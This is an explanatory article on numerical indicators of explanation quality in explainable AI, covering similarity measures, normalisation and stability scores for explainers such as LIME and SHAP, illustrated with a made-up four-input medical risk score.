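# Quantitative indicators of explanation quality in explainable AI: similarity, stability, consistency, bias detection and execution time

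## Explanations, explainers and the origin of the indicators

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that develops methods for showing people why a model gave a particular output. If a hospital's model rates a patient as high risk, an XAI method might attribute half of that rating to the patient's blood glucose. Different methods can explain the same output differently, so researchers have devised numerical indicators of explanation quality. Each indicator is a defined procedure for computing a score from explanations. Some indicators measure whether an explanation stays the same when the method runs twice. Others measure whether similar patients get similar explanations, whether the explanations expose an unfair model, or how many seconds they take to compute.

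The demand for explanations comes from black-box models. A black box is a model whose inputs and outputs are in plain view but whose route from one to the other nobody can follow. The cause is often size rather than secrecy: Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of ways to evaluate explanations, trace the opacity of deep neural networks to complex architectures with millions of learned parameters. At the other extreme stands a model with four inputs and four fixed weights, such as this made-up medical risk score:

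risk = 0.50 × glucose + 0.30 × BMI + 0.15 × age + 0.05 × blood pressure

BMI (body mass index) measures weight relative to height. Each of the four inputs ranges from 0 to 1. The patient of interest has every input at 1 and so scores 1.00. The baseline, or reference case, has every input at 0 and scores 0. This model makes a good running example because readers can work out the right explanation from the formula and compare other explanations with it.

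### Four forms of explanation

An explainer is a separate procedure that produces post hoc explanations of a model after training, without changing the model. The explainers that matter most here are local, meaning they explain one output at a time, and model-agnostic, meaning they treat the model as a black box and only need to run it on chosen inputs.

The most common form of explanation is the attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For the patient above, raising glucose from 0 to 1 adds 0.50 to the score, whatever the other inputs are. Doing the same for the other inputs gives explanation A, (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05). These contributions are exact only relative to a baseline with every input at 0. If the baseline is instead a patient with every input at 0.5, the exact contributions are (0.25, 0.15, 0.075, 0.025). *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine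 Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) gives an example where the baseline is an average. A model prices a house at 600,000 when the average house costs 500,000. The house's size adds 40,000, its location adds 80,000 and its poor condition subtracts 20,000, which accounts for the difference of 100,000.

Some explanations are rules instead. Suppose the hospital flags every patient who scores 0.75 or more. Then "if glucose and BMI are both at 1, the model flags the patient" is a correct rule, because those two inputs bring the score to 0.80 and neither age nor blood pressure can lower it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the outcome. For example, with glucose at 0.4 instead of 1, this patient would have scored 0.70 and not been flagged. A surrogate model is a simpler model that approximates the black box, either everywhere or only near one case, so that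 people can read it instead.

The form of an explanation affects how easily it can be measured. It is easy to compute the distance between two lists of four numbers, but much less obvious how to measure the distance between two rules. Honegger therefore restricts the framework in the thesis to explainers that output importance values for features (the inputs of a model). To compare attributions with rules, one must either translate the rules into numbers or find something else that both have in common, and this choice can affect which explainer scores better.

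### How the explainers work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME generates many randomly altered copies of the case, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies that lie closer to the original. The coefficients of that local surrogate are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

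Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, *z* runs over the altered copies, π(z) is a weight that falls off with distance from the original case, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, usually a cap on the number of features. The paper's own illustration is a patient whom a model diagnoses with flu: sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

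If LIME explains the risk score using altered copies that switch some inputs back to the baseline, the results lie exactly on a linear formula, and almost any reasonable sample of copies recovers explanation A. If the explanation is limited to two features, the coefficients for glucose and BMI absorb whatever age and blood pressure contributed in that particular sample, so they vary slightly from one sample to the next. Real black boxes are not linear, so their explanations depend on the sample even without this limit. The user's settings also affect the explanation. *Explainable AI*, a 2020 review of interpretability methods, cites a theoretical analysis in which poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

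SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value, a way of dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. The inputs are the players, the payoff is the difference between the model's output and the baseline output, and each input receives the average change it makes when it joins a group of other inputs. For input *i* among *n* inputs,

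φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out *i*, and *v* is the model's output when only the members of a group take the patient's values. In the risk score glucose adds 0.50 to every group, so its average is 0.50 and SHAP reproduces A. The averaging starts to matter when inputs interact. If the formula added a further 0.20 whenever glucose and BMI were both at 1, glucose would contribute 0.50 to groups without BMI and 0.70 to groups with it. Its Shapley value would be 0.60, and that of BMI would be 0.40.

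Lundberg and Lee prove that only one attribution of this additive kind has a certain set of desirable properties. Honegger lists the usual ones for Shapley values: an input that never changes the output gets zero, two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, and the shares sum to the output minus the average output. The proof is an advantage over LIME, but it determines how to divide the credit only if one accepts the properties and the baseline, and it does not show whether seeing the result helps a doctor.

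Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation. They require eight groups per input when there are four inputs, and 262,144 per input when there are 19, as in one of Honegger's data sets. People therefore use approximations, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the two best known. Kernel SHAP works on any model and combines LIME's linear fit with Shapley values. Tree SHAP works only on models that consist of decision trees. A score reported for "SHAP" may refer to either method, and the two behave very differently.

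Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, produces rules. It searches for a short list of conditions under which changing the other inputs almost never changes the model's decision. The rule about glucose and BMI above is an anchor. Its precision is 100%, because the decision never changes while the rule applies, but its coverage, the share of patients it applies to, may be tiny. *Improving LIME Stability via Density-Awareness*, a 2026 comparison of explainers, lists precision and coverage for Anchors but not for LIME or Tree SHAP, and does the reverse for the usual measure of how well a surrogate fits.

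The other three explainers that healthcare researchers later compared are LORE, ILIME and MAPLE. LORE (local rule-based explanations) fits a small decision tree to artificial cases near the one being explained, then extracts a rule and counterfactuals from the tree. In *ILIME* (2019), ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues introduced ILIME as an improvement on LIME. It explains an output through the instances that influenced it most. MAPLE uses a group of decision trees to find the training cases most relevant to the patient and fits a linear model to them.

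### Evaluation with people and evaluation by computation

With so many explainers available, someone has to choose between them. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that the field relied largely on the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three more rigorous kinds of evaluation.

Two of these kinds of evaluation involve people. In application-grounded evaluation, real users, such as doctors making diagnoses, do their work with the explanations, and the researcher checks whether they do it better. Doshi-Velez and Kim want the comparison to include explanations written by humans, since a doctor might learn just as much from a colleague. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that laypeople can take part. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or they might do forward simulation,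 in which they see an input with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

In functionally grounded evaluation, the researcher computes a formal property as a proxy for explanation quality, without human participants. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy, a condition that later work has often overlooked. They also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

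Computed scores spread anyway, partly because experiments with people take time, money and ethical approval. Honegger calls questionnaires time-consuming, potentially expensive and tedious, and wanted a procedure that a computer could run unattended. Honegger also found no standard measures for comparing explainers, whereas classifiers can be compared using standard accuracy measures. Human ratings are a poor substitute because, as Dembinsky and colleagues report, ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the participants' cultural background. Showing readers a few sensible-looking explanations is worse, since the researcher can pick the ones that make the explainer look good.

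The most basic reason is that nobody has the correct explanation of a real black box to compare against, because that would require knowing how the model reasons internally, which is what the explainer is supposed to reveal. If an explanation names blood pressure as the main cause of a high score, a surprised doctor cannot tell whether the model relies on blood pressure or the explainer has misreported it. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the same problem for image classifiers. They distinguish faithfulness, or fidelity (how well an explanation reflects what drives the model), from plausibility (how well it matches what people expect). An explanation can match what doctors expect and still misrepresent the model.

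Many of the indicators compare explanations with one another because there is no known correct explanation to compare them with. This can show whether two runs agree, but not whether either is right. For example, an explainer that returned (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) for every patient would be perfectly repeatable and stable under small changes in the input, and would take almost no time to run. Dembinsky and colleagues, who collected computed metrics from 362 publications, still regard evaluation with people as the gold standard for judging whether explanations help anyone.

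### Where the list of indicators comes from

The first part of the list comes from Honegger's master's thesis, written with a German data-science consultancy. The thesis requires that identical cases get identical explanations (identity), different cases get different explanations (separability), and similar cases get similar explanations (stability). The explainer in the previous paragraph fails separability. Honegger recommends reporting how often an explainer meets each requirement instead of failing it for a single lapse. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) later credited Honegger with the identity requirement and gave formal criteria for identity and separability.

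Honegger tested the requirements on LIME and Tree SHAP, using a model of Seattle house prices. SHAP met the identity requirement for all 5,355 houses and LIME met it for none, because LIME draws a new random sample each time unless the user fixes the random seed. Honegger found it reassuring that SHAP did better overall, as it had in a user study by Lundberg and Lee. This is weak support, because with only two explainers, an indicator that ranked them at random would match the user study half the time.

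Four researchers working on healthcare data, Radwa ElShawi, Youssef Sherif, Mouaz Al-Mallah and Sherif Sakr, added bias detection and execution time to the list. They were motivated by clinicians' difficulty trusting complex models and by the EU's data protection regulation, which had made verifiable predictions more important. Their June 2019 conference paper, *Interpretability in healthcare a comparative study of local machine learning interpretability techniques* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2019), compared LIME, SHAP and Anchors on several real healthcare data sets. It measured identity, stability and separability, as well as similarity, execution time and bias detection. A longer article, *Interpretability in healthcare* (ElShawi, Sherif and colleagues, 2021), added LORE, ILIME and MAPLE to the comparison. It presents similarity, bias detection, execution time and trust as its four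 proposed measures, though only trust was new since the conference paper.

| Indicator | 2019: LIME, SHAP, Anchors | 2021: the same three plus LORE, ILIME, MAPLE |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | LIME lowest | MAPLE highest, LIME lowest |
| Separability | LIME highest | LIME highest |
| Execution time | SHAP fastest on average | SHAP fastest on average |
| Bias detection | SHAP best | SHAP and MAPLE best |
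| Trust | not measured | Anchors highest |
| Stability, similarity | no leader named | no leader named |

No explainer ranks first on every indicator, so anyone who wants a single ranking must first decide which indicators matter more. Some places in the table are also better supported than others. LIME's last place on identity and first place on separability held on every data set in both studies, as did MAPLE's lead on identity and Anchors' lead on trust in 2021, whereas SHAP's place on speed is based on an average. One sign that the later comparison is fair is that the researchers do not name their own explainer, ILIME, as the leader on any indicator.

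LIME's odd pair of results may well have a single cause, its randomness. An explainer with a random component will rarely give the same explanation twice, whether for one case or for two different cases. If randomness is the cause, LIME's separability score partly reflects noise. Honegger's results on house prices are weak evidence against this. SHAP gave different houses identical explanations in 28 of more than 28 million comparisons, and LIME did so in 134. The speed result does not generalize either, since Honegger found Kernel SHAP far slower than LIME on a neural network.

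ElShawi and colleagues' list also includes indicators from both sides of the division that Doshi-Velez and Kim drew. A computer can calculate identity or execution time without human participants, but the bias result came from people who tried to spot a biased model by looking at explanations.

Consistency means how little an explanation changes when the same explainer is applied again to the same case and the same model. The list does not include it under that name, but identity is its strict form. The word also has other uses. Honegger calls the whole set of three requirements "explanation consistency", and in SHAP's theory consistency concerns what happens to an attribution when the model itself changes.

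Indicators of this kind are still in use. *An Explainable Attention-Enhanced Deep Learning Model for Memory-Forensic Malware Detection* (2026) compares SHAP with LIME on agreement about the top ten features, stability and running time. It also warns that its stability comparison is not fully controlled, because the randomness in the two explainers came from different sources.

### Three explanations of one patient

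Most of these indicators need a way to measure how close two explanations are. In the running example, comparing two faulty explanations of the same patient with the exact one shows why this is harder than it sounds.

| Explanation | Glucose | BMI | Age | Blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (exact) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B (top two swapped) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C (first exaggerated) | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

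All three sum to 1.00, the patient's score minus the baseline score, so checking the total does not reveal the errors in B and C. Two of B's four numbers are exactly right, but its main cause is wrong. The four inputs are in the right order in C, although every number is wrong.

Whether B or C is worse depends on what the doctor wants to know. A doctor deciding which problem to treat first should prefer C, since it correctly ranks glucose above BMI. A doctor estimating how far the score would fall if glucose returned to the baseline should prefer B, since the true fall is 0.50 and B predicts 0.30, while C predicts 0.80. A formula that compares only the order of the inputs will rate C higher, and a formula that compares the sizes of the numbers may rate B higher.

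## Similarity: measuring how close two explanations are

A similarity measure is a formula that takes two explanations and returns one number for how close they are. Some formulas return a distance, where 0 means identical, and others return a similarity, where 1 means identical. Most quality indicators use a similarity measure, with execution time the main exception. Identity requires a distance of 0, separability requires a distance above 0, and stability and consistency scores measure how large the distance is.

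*Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) calls the similarity measure "the engine that drives the comparison process". Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, fit several published stability formulas into one template that leaves the choice of distance measure open. Three papers from 2026 that report a stability score use different measures, so a score of 0.8 means something different in each. *MESD* uses Euclidean distance, *A PI-Dual-STGCN Fault Diagnosis Model Based on the SHAP-LLM Joint Explanation Framework* uses cosine similarity, and *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* uses the overlap between lists of the top ten features.

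### Comparing the sizes of the numbers

The simplest way to compare two attributions is to subtract one from the other, feature by feature. The Lp distances combine those differences:

d(a, b) = (Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the sum of the absolute differences. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and as p grows it approaches the largest single difference. In the running example, the exact explanation A is (0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05), B is (0.30, 0.50, 0.15, 0.05) and C is (0.80, 0.12, 0.06, 0.02). The Euclidean distance from A to B is √(0.20² + 0.20²) = 0.283, and from A to C it is √(0.30² + 0.18² + 0.09² + 0.03²) = 0.362. B is closer to A than C is, both by this measure and with p = 1 (0.40 against 0.60).

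Cosine similarity treats each attribution as an arrow and measures the angle between the arrows:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² · √Σ bᵢ²)

Cosine similarity is 0.89 for B and 0.91 for C, so C is now slightly closer. Part of C's error only lengthens its vector, which does not change the angle. The score ranges from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1 when no attribution is negative, as with the shares of absolute SHAP values in *Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024).

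Two explanations can easily have a high cosine similarity when all their values are positive. The useless explainer that gives every input 0.25 has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with A. Its Euclidean distance from A is 0.339, which makes it closer to the truth than C, even though C ranks every input correctly and the useless one ranks none. It therefore helps to report an uninformative explanation's score on the same data.

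Converting a distance into a similarity can also mislead, because the score depends on the scale of the attributions. *MESD* uses 1/(1 + distance) and describes highly inconsistent explanations as approaching zero. But two non-negative attributions that each sum to 1 are at most √2 apart, so their score cannot fall below 0.41. B would score 0.78, but only 0.03 if the explainer reported the same attributions in percentage points.

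### Comparing the order

Rank correlations keep the order of the features and discard the sizes. For n features without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a feature's places in the two rankings. B moves two features by one place each, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. C has every feature in its right place and scores 1.00. Kendall's rank correlation counts pairs of features:

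τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four features make six pairs and B reverses one of them, which gives (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Both formulas give a swap at the bottom of the list the same weight as one at the top. An explanation that swapped age and blood pressure would also get a ρ of 0.80, although few doctors would consider that error important. This becomes a serious problem with hundreds of features, most with importance scores close to zero, because the order of the negligible features is mostly noise, yet it determines most of the score.

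Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the share of features that two lists have in common in their first place, then in their first two places, then three, and so on, and adds up these shares with weights that shrink by a factor p at each step. On a four-item list, B scores 0.47 out of a possible 1 with p = 0.5, and 0.71 with p = 0.9, because the weights shrink more slowly. The choice of p can decide the outcome of an experiment, since studies of adversarial attacks need a threshold at which an explanation counts as changed. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* uses thresholds of 30, 40, 50 and 60%. At 50%, B would count as changed with p = 0.5 but not with p = 0.9.

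Ranked lists are harder to compare when they contain different features. LIME often returns only a few features, so a word or a lab value may appear in one explanation and be absent from the next. Kendall's measure then has no pair to compare, and neither does Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each feature has moved. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) describes a penalty for features missing from one of the lists, but does not use it because the explanations it compares usually have few such features.

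### Comparing the top features

The bluntest option is to compare only the sets of the k most important features. Top-k overlap is the number of shared features divided by k. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

With k = 1, B scores 0 because its top feature is BMI and A's is glucose. With k = 2, B scores 1 because both have the same top two features, and the measure ignores their order.

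When two lists of equal length partly overlap, their Jaccard index is lower than the share of features they have in common. Two top-ten lists that share nine features have an overlap of 0.90 but a Jaccard index of 9/11, or 0.82. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* computed SHAP explanations in five runs with different random seeds and found mean Jaccard values of 0.87 and 0.81 on its two data sets. On average, then, two runs shared about nine of their top ten features.

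Whether nine out of ten is impressive depends on how many features there are. With 11 features, any two top-ten lists share at least nine, so even random lists score 0.82 or more. This can happen in practice. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, compared top-ten lists on data whose encodings ranged from 11 features to 1,654. Their formula corrects for chance:

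stability by subset = 1 − (average variance of each feature's presence) / ((k/d)(1 − k/d))

Here *d* is the number of features, and a feature's presence is 1 if an explanation selects it and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the variance expected if the explainer picked k features at random each time. A plain Jaccard index does not correct for chance, so reports that use it should also give the number of features.

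### Which measure suits which purpose

| Measure | B against A | C against A | Nearer to A | Suits a reader who wants to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.283 | 0.362 | B | how much each input adds |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.91 | C | the balance among inputs, whatever the units |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.80 | 1.00 | C | the full ranking |
| Kendall's τ | 0.67 | 1.00 | C | the full ranking |
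| Jaccard, top 1 | 0 | 1 | C | the main cause |
| Jaccard, top 2 | 1 | 1 | tie | which inputs belong on a short list |

*Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (2022) notes that no similarity metric is generally accepted and that the right one depends on the use and on how people see the explanation. It favours Spearman where users see a ranked list of important features. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) takes a similar view of tabular data, suggests that cosine may be the best choice for text and images, and considers the general question open. Spearman is a reasonable choice for ranked lists, but much software draws attributions as bars. A doctor who sees C as a bar chart will notice that the bar for glucose is much longer than the others, an error that rank correlation would not detect.

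Correlation has the same limitation when researchers measure variation between runs. Velmurugan and colleagues point out that Pearson's correlation, which uses the values rather than their ranks, shows the general trend of importance but not how much a feature's weight varies. They therefore report a score based on the variance of the weights alongside the score for top features.

### Heat maps, rules and written explanations

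For images, an attribution is a heat map with one number per pixel. Euclidean distance works on heat maps, but it takes each pixel separately and takes no account of patterns among neighbours. Researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which engineers developed to compare an image with a degraded copy. For a small window of pixels x in one map and the matching window y in the other,

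SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the mean of a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. The score for the whole map is the average over all windows. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero, and they also have a side effect: where both maps are blank, the formula gives exactly 1. Two heat maps that each highlight one small spot, in opposite corners, can therefore score high because they share so much empty background. The constants also depend on the range of pixel values the user declares. If the real values are far smaller than that range, the constants swamp everything else and almost any two maps look the same.

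Rules can be compared in at least three ways: by the features they mention, the conditions they set and the patients they cover. Take the rule "glucose at 1 and BMI at 1" and the looser rule "glucose at 1 and BMI at least 0.9", both of which correctly lead the model to flag the patient. They mention the same features, so the Jaccard index over features is 1. They share one of three distinct conditions, so the index over conditions is 0.33. If the first rule covers 40 patients and the second covers those 40 plus 10 more, the index over patients is 0.80. The patient index usually matters most to someone who has to apply the rules, but it depends on which patients are in the data.

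Measures for written explanations mostly count shared words or shared sequences of words. "Glucose raised the risk more than BMI" and "BMI raised the risk more than glucose" contain the same words, so their Jaccard index is 1, although they contradict each other. "High blood sugar contributed more than body weight" agrees with the first sentence but shares only two words with it, so their index is 0.15. Counting pairs of adjacent words helps a little, since the contradictory sentences share four of their six pairs. A language model can also turn each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine between the lists then measures their similarity. This works much better on paraphrases, but texts on the same subject tend to score high even when they disagree about it.

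### Why attributions need normalising first

Explainers produce scores on different scales. Gawantka and colleagues list some common ranges: SHAP values can be any number, the Gini importance used with decision trees lies between 0 and 1, and correlation coefficients lie between −1 and 1. Even SHAP values for the same classifier may add up to a change in probability or a change in log-odds, depending on the user's settings. A rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.9 is a change of 0.4 in probability but about 2.2 in log-odds.

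The distance between explanations also depends on the baseline. Changing every baseline input from 0 to 0.5 halves the exact contributions. The explanations for the two baselines are both correct, but the Euclidean distance between them is 0.302, greater than the distance between A and the wrong explanation B. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) found in simulations that attribution methods produce different magnitudes because they have different objectives, and that the baseline is a notable influence.

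Normalising puts attributions on a common scale, and there are several ways to do it. A, B and C already sum to 1, so dividing by the total changes nothing. The other usual choices reverse the Euclidean result:

| Normalisation | A to B | A to C | Nearer to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total | 0.283 | 0.362 | B |
| Divide by the largest value | 0.566 | 0.509 | C |
| Min-max (smallest becomes 0, largest becomes 1) | 0.629 | 0.460 | C |
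| Divide by the length of the arrow | 0.468 | 0.425 | C |

C's main fault is that its value for glucose is too high. Dividing by the largest value, or using min-max normalisation, sets glucose to 1 in both A and C, which removes C's largest error before the distance is calculated. So if a paper reports Euclidean distance without saying how the values were normalised, readers can't tell which explanation would score as closer.

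Dividing by each feature's standard deviation across the data set has the opposite effect. *SHAP and LIME*, a study of credit risk, uses this standardised Euclidean distance to cluster explanations. If the four medical inputs vary equally among patients, the standard deviations of their contributions are proportional to the model's weights. C's error of 0.03 on blood pressure then counts as much as its error of 0.30 on glucose. This is useful for finding unusual patients, but much less useful to a doctor who is worried about the total score.

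Whether to keep the sign of the values is a separate decision. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of heat-map methods, takes absolute values and then applies min-max, since some of its methods produce signed values and others only positive ones. This suits its aim of measuring where the relevance lies. In the medical example, though, taking absolute values would hide a gross error. An explanation that gave glucose −0.50 instead of 0.50 would suggest that high glucose protects the patient, yet it would become identical to A. Its cosine with A is −0.37 with the sign and 1 without. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) observes that researchers commonly use either signed or absolute values, even though the two give distinct explanations of a prediction.

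Normalising can also remove real information. A patient with every input at 0.1 scores only 0.10, but dividing the contributions by their total makes that patient's explanation identical to that of the patient who scores 1.00. Dividing by the total can also fail when some contributions are negative. For example, contributions of 0.50 and −0.49 sum to 0.01, so they become 50 and −49. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids this.

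### The similarity indicator

The similarity indicator that ElShawi and colleagues proposed applies a distance to groups of real cases. The idea is that similar patients should receive similar explanations. One first groups similar cases, typically with a clustering algorithm. One then explains every case, computes the distance between each pair of explanations in the same group, and averages. For a group of m cases with explanations e₁ to eₘ, the average is

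D = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ d(eᵢ, eⱼ)

where the sum runs over every pair, and the final score is the average of D over the groups. Despite the indicator's name, a low score is good, because the score is a distance. Stability rests on the same idea but usually compares a case with artificial copies, whereas here every case is real.

Suppose four patients all have BMI, age and blood pressure values of 1, and glucose values of 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Their exact explanations differ only in the contribution of glucose, which is 0.50, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10. If the clustering puts the two high-glucose patients in one group and the two low-glucose patients in another, the distance within each group is 0.05, and so is the score. If it puts all four in one group, the score is the average distance over the six pairs, which is 0.25. The explanations are identical and exactly right in both cases. Different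 clustering algorithms and settings can therefore make one explainer look five times worse, so comparisons between explainers are fair only if they all use the same groups. The inputs also need scaling, because clustering on raw units groups patients mainly by the measurement with the largest numbers.

The score also depends directly on the scale of the output. An explainer that halved every contribution would score 0.025 on the two groups, twice as good as the correct explainer's 0.05, and one that gave every patient the same explanation would score a perfect 0. Dividing each explanation by its total removes the advantage of halving but distorts the comparison between groups. The two high-glucose patients are then 0.032 apart and the two low-glucose patients 0.077 apart, although both pairs were 0.05 apart before. This happens because the low-glucose patients have smaller totals, so the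 same difference is a larger share.

A useful remedy is to compare distances within groups with distances between groups. *Building trust in deep learning-based immune response predictors with interpretable explanations* did this for LIME and SHAP on a model that predicts immune responses to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The researchers sorted peptides into ten clusters of roughly 700 to 1,000, explained 100 from each cluster, and calculated the Euclidean distances between all pairs of explanations, first within clusters and then between them. But the study shows between-cluster distances only for the six most unrelated pairs of clusters, where the contrast should be greatest. In the medical example, the average distance is 0.05 within groups and 0.35 between them, a ratio of one to seven whether the explainer reports fractions or percentages. The constant explainer gets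 0 for both, which shows that its explanations don't distinguish between groups.

Cases can also be grouped by outcome rather than by inputs. *A robust framework to investigate the reliability and stability*, a study of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, groups subjects by their true and predicted diagnosis and measures the cosine distance between SHAP values within each group. For classifiers, Honegger starts from the explanations instead, clustering them and using the Jaccard index to check whether cases with the same predicted class fall in the same cluster. Both approaches assume that cases with the same outcome should have similar explanations, which is doubtful. The risk score can flag one patient mainly for glucose and another mainly for age and BMI, and an accurate explainer should give them different explanations.

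### Explainers with different kinds of output

These problems get worse when the comparison includes an explainer such as Anchors, which produces rules instead of numbers. To use a rule in a distance formula, researchers usually write 1 for each feature it mentions and 0 for the rest. For the patient with every input at 1, the rule about glucose and BMI becomes (1, 1, 0, 0). If glucose drops to 0.8, those two inputs contribute only 0.70, short of the 0.75 needed to flag the patient, so the rule needs a third condition, perhaps on age. The new rule, (1, 1, 1, 0), is a distance of 1 from the first, whereas the exact attributions are only 0.10 apart. If glucose dropped only to 0.95, the rule would not change, but the attributions would move by 0.025. A rule explainer's similarity score therefore depends heavily on how many groups straddle a point where the rule changes.

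When explainers produce different kinds of output, some researchers compare feature rankings or sets of features instead of exact values. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) compared explainers by Spearman correlation and by the Jaccard index of the top ten features. It did not compare the importance scores themselves because LIME limits the number of features, which generally makes the remaining scores higher. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) likewise recommends rank correlation for comparing additive explanations, whose contributions sum to the output, with non-additive ones. Rank correlation works well for two lists of numbers, but a rule that mentions two of four features produces a tie for first place and another for last, which leaves very little order to correlate. Often a rule and an attribution can be compared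 only by which features they mention, and this discards the sizes and signs of the attribution and the thresholds of the rule.

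## Stability: what happens when the input changes slightly

Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. In the medical example, if a patient's glucose drops from 1.00 to 0.99, a doctor would expect almost the same explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, give two reasons for requiring this. First, an explanation should hold for nearby inputs as well as for the exact input it explains. Second, people also use explanations to predict, for instance, how the risk would change if glucose fell a little, and that works only if the explanation still applies after the fall.

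Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call this property robustness, while Dembinsky and colleagues call it continuity and list it separately from consistency. In *T-Explainer*, Ortigossa, Dias and colleagues (2024) use "stable" more broadly, for explainers that give consistent results both for similar cases and over repeated runs on the same case. The measures below cover only changes in the input.

Most stability scores come from the same procedure. The researcher gets neighbours of a case by changing it slightly or by finding similar real cases. The explainer then explains the case and every neighbour, while the model stays fixed. The researcher measures how much each neighbour's explanation differs from the original one, usually by Euclidean distance, then reduces these differences to one number per case, most often the largest difference, and averages that number over many cases.

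### The local Lipschitz estimate and maximum sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and take the largest ratio they can find:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within distance ε of x

Here e(x) is the explanation of case x, and the bars stand for Euclidean length. The name comes from Lipschitz continuity, which means a function's output never moves more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. The estimate is local because nobody expects very different patients to get similar explanations.

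Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the largest ratio with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next neighbour to try. They allowed 200 tries per case, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to run.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a radius r:

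S(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖, over all x′ within distance r of x

Two measures of instability compare the explanation of an input x with the explanations of inputs within a radius r of it. L(x) is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input, and S(x) is the largest change in the explanation itself. Lower scores are better for both. Some researchers prefer S(x) because some explanations of neural networks jump between points that are almost identical. L(x) then has no upper limit, whereas S(x) stays finite as long as the attributions do, and random sampling can estimate it. For the same radius, S(x) is never greater than r times L(x).

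Suppose a patient has every input at 1, and an explainer returns the exact explanation, A. For a near neighbour with glucose at 0.9, it returns B, which swaps the values for glucose and BMI. For a far neighbour with glucose at 0.5, it returns C, which exaggerates the value for glucose.

| | Near neighbour | Far neighbour | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the patient | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Change in explanation | 0.283 | 0.362 | 0.362 (maximum sensitivity) |
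| Change divided by distance | 2.83 | 0.72 | 2.83 (Lipschitz estimate) |
| Change, exact explainer | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Change divided by distance, exact explainer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The near neighbour determines the Lipschitz estimate and the far neighbour determines the maximum sensitivity, so a developer repairing this explainer would start with a different patient depending on which score they used.

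The exact explainer does not score 0, because glucose should contribute less when its level is lower. The exact scores give some idea of how bad the faulty ones are. The faulty Lipschitz estimate is nearly six times the exact one, but the faulty maximum sensitivity is less than 1.5 times the exact one. Nobody has these reference values for a real black box, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value is ideal and only compare explainers with one another.

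Stability scores also depend on the kind of attribution. An explainer that reported the model's four weights, instead of each input's contribution, would score a perfect 0 on both measures because the weights are the same for every patient. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing explanations only with others of the same kind.
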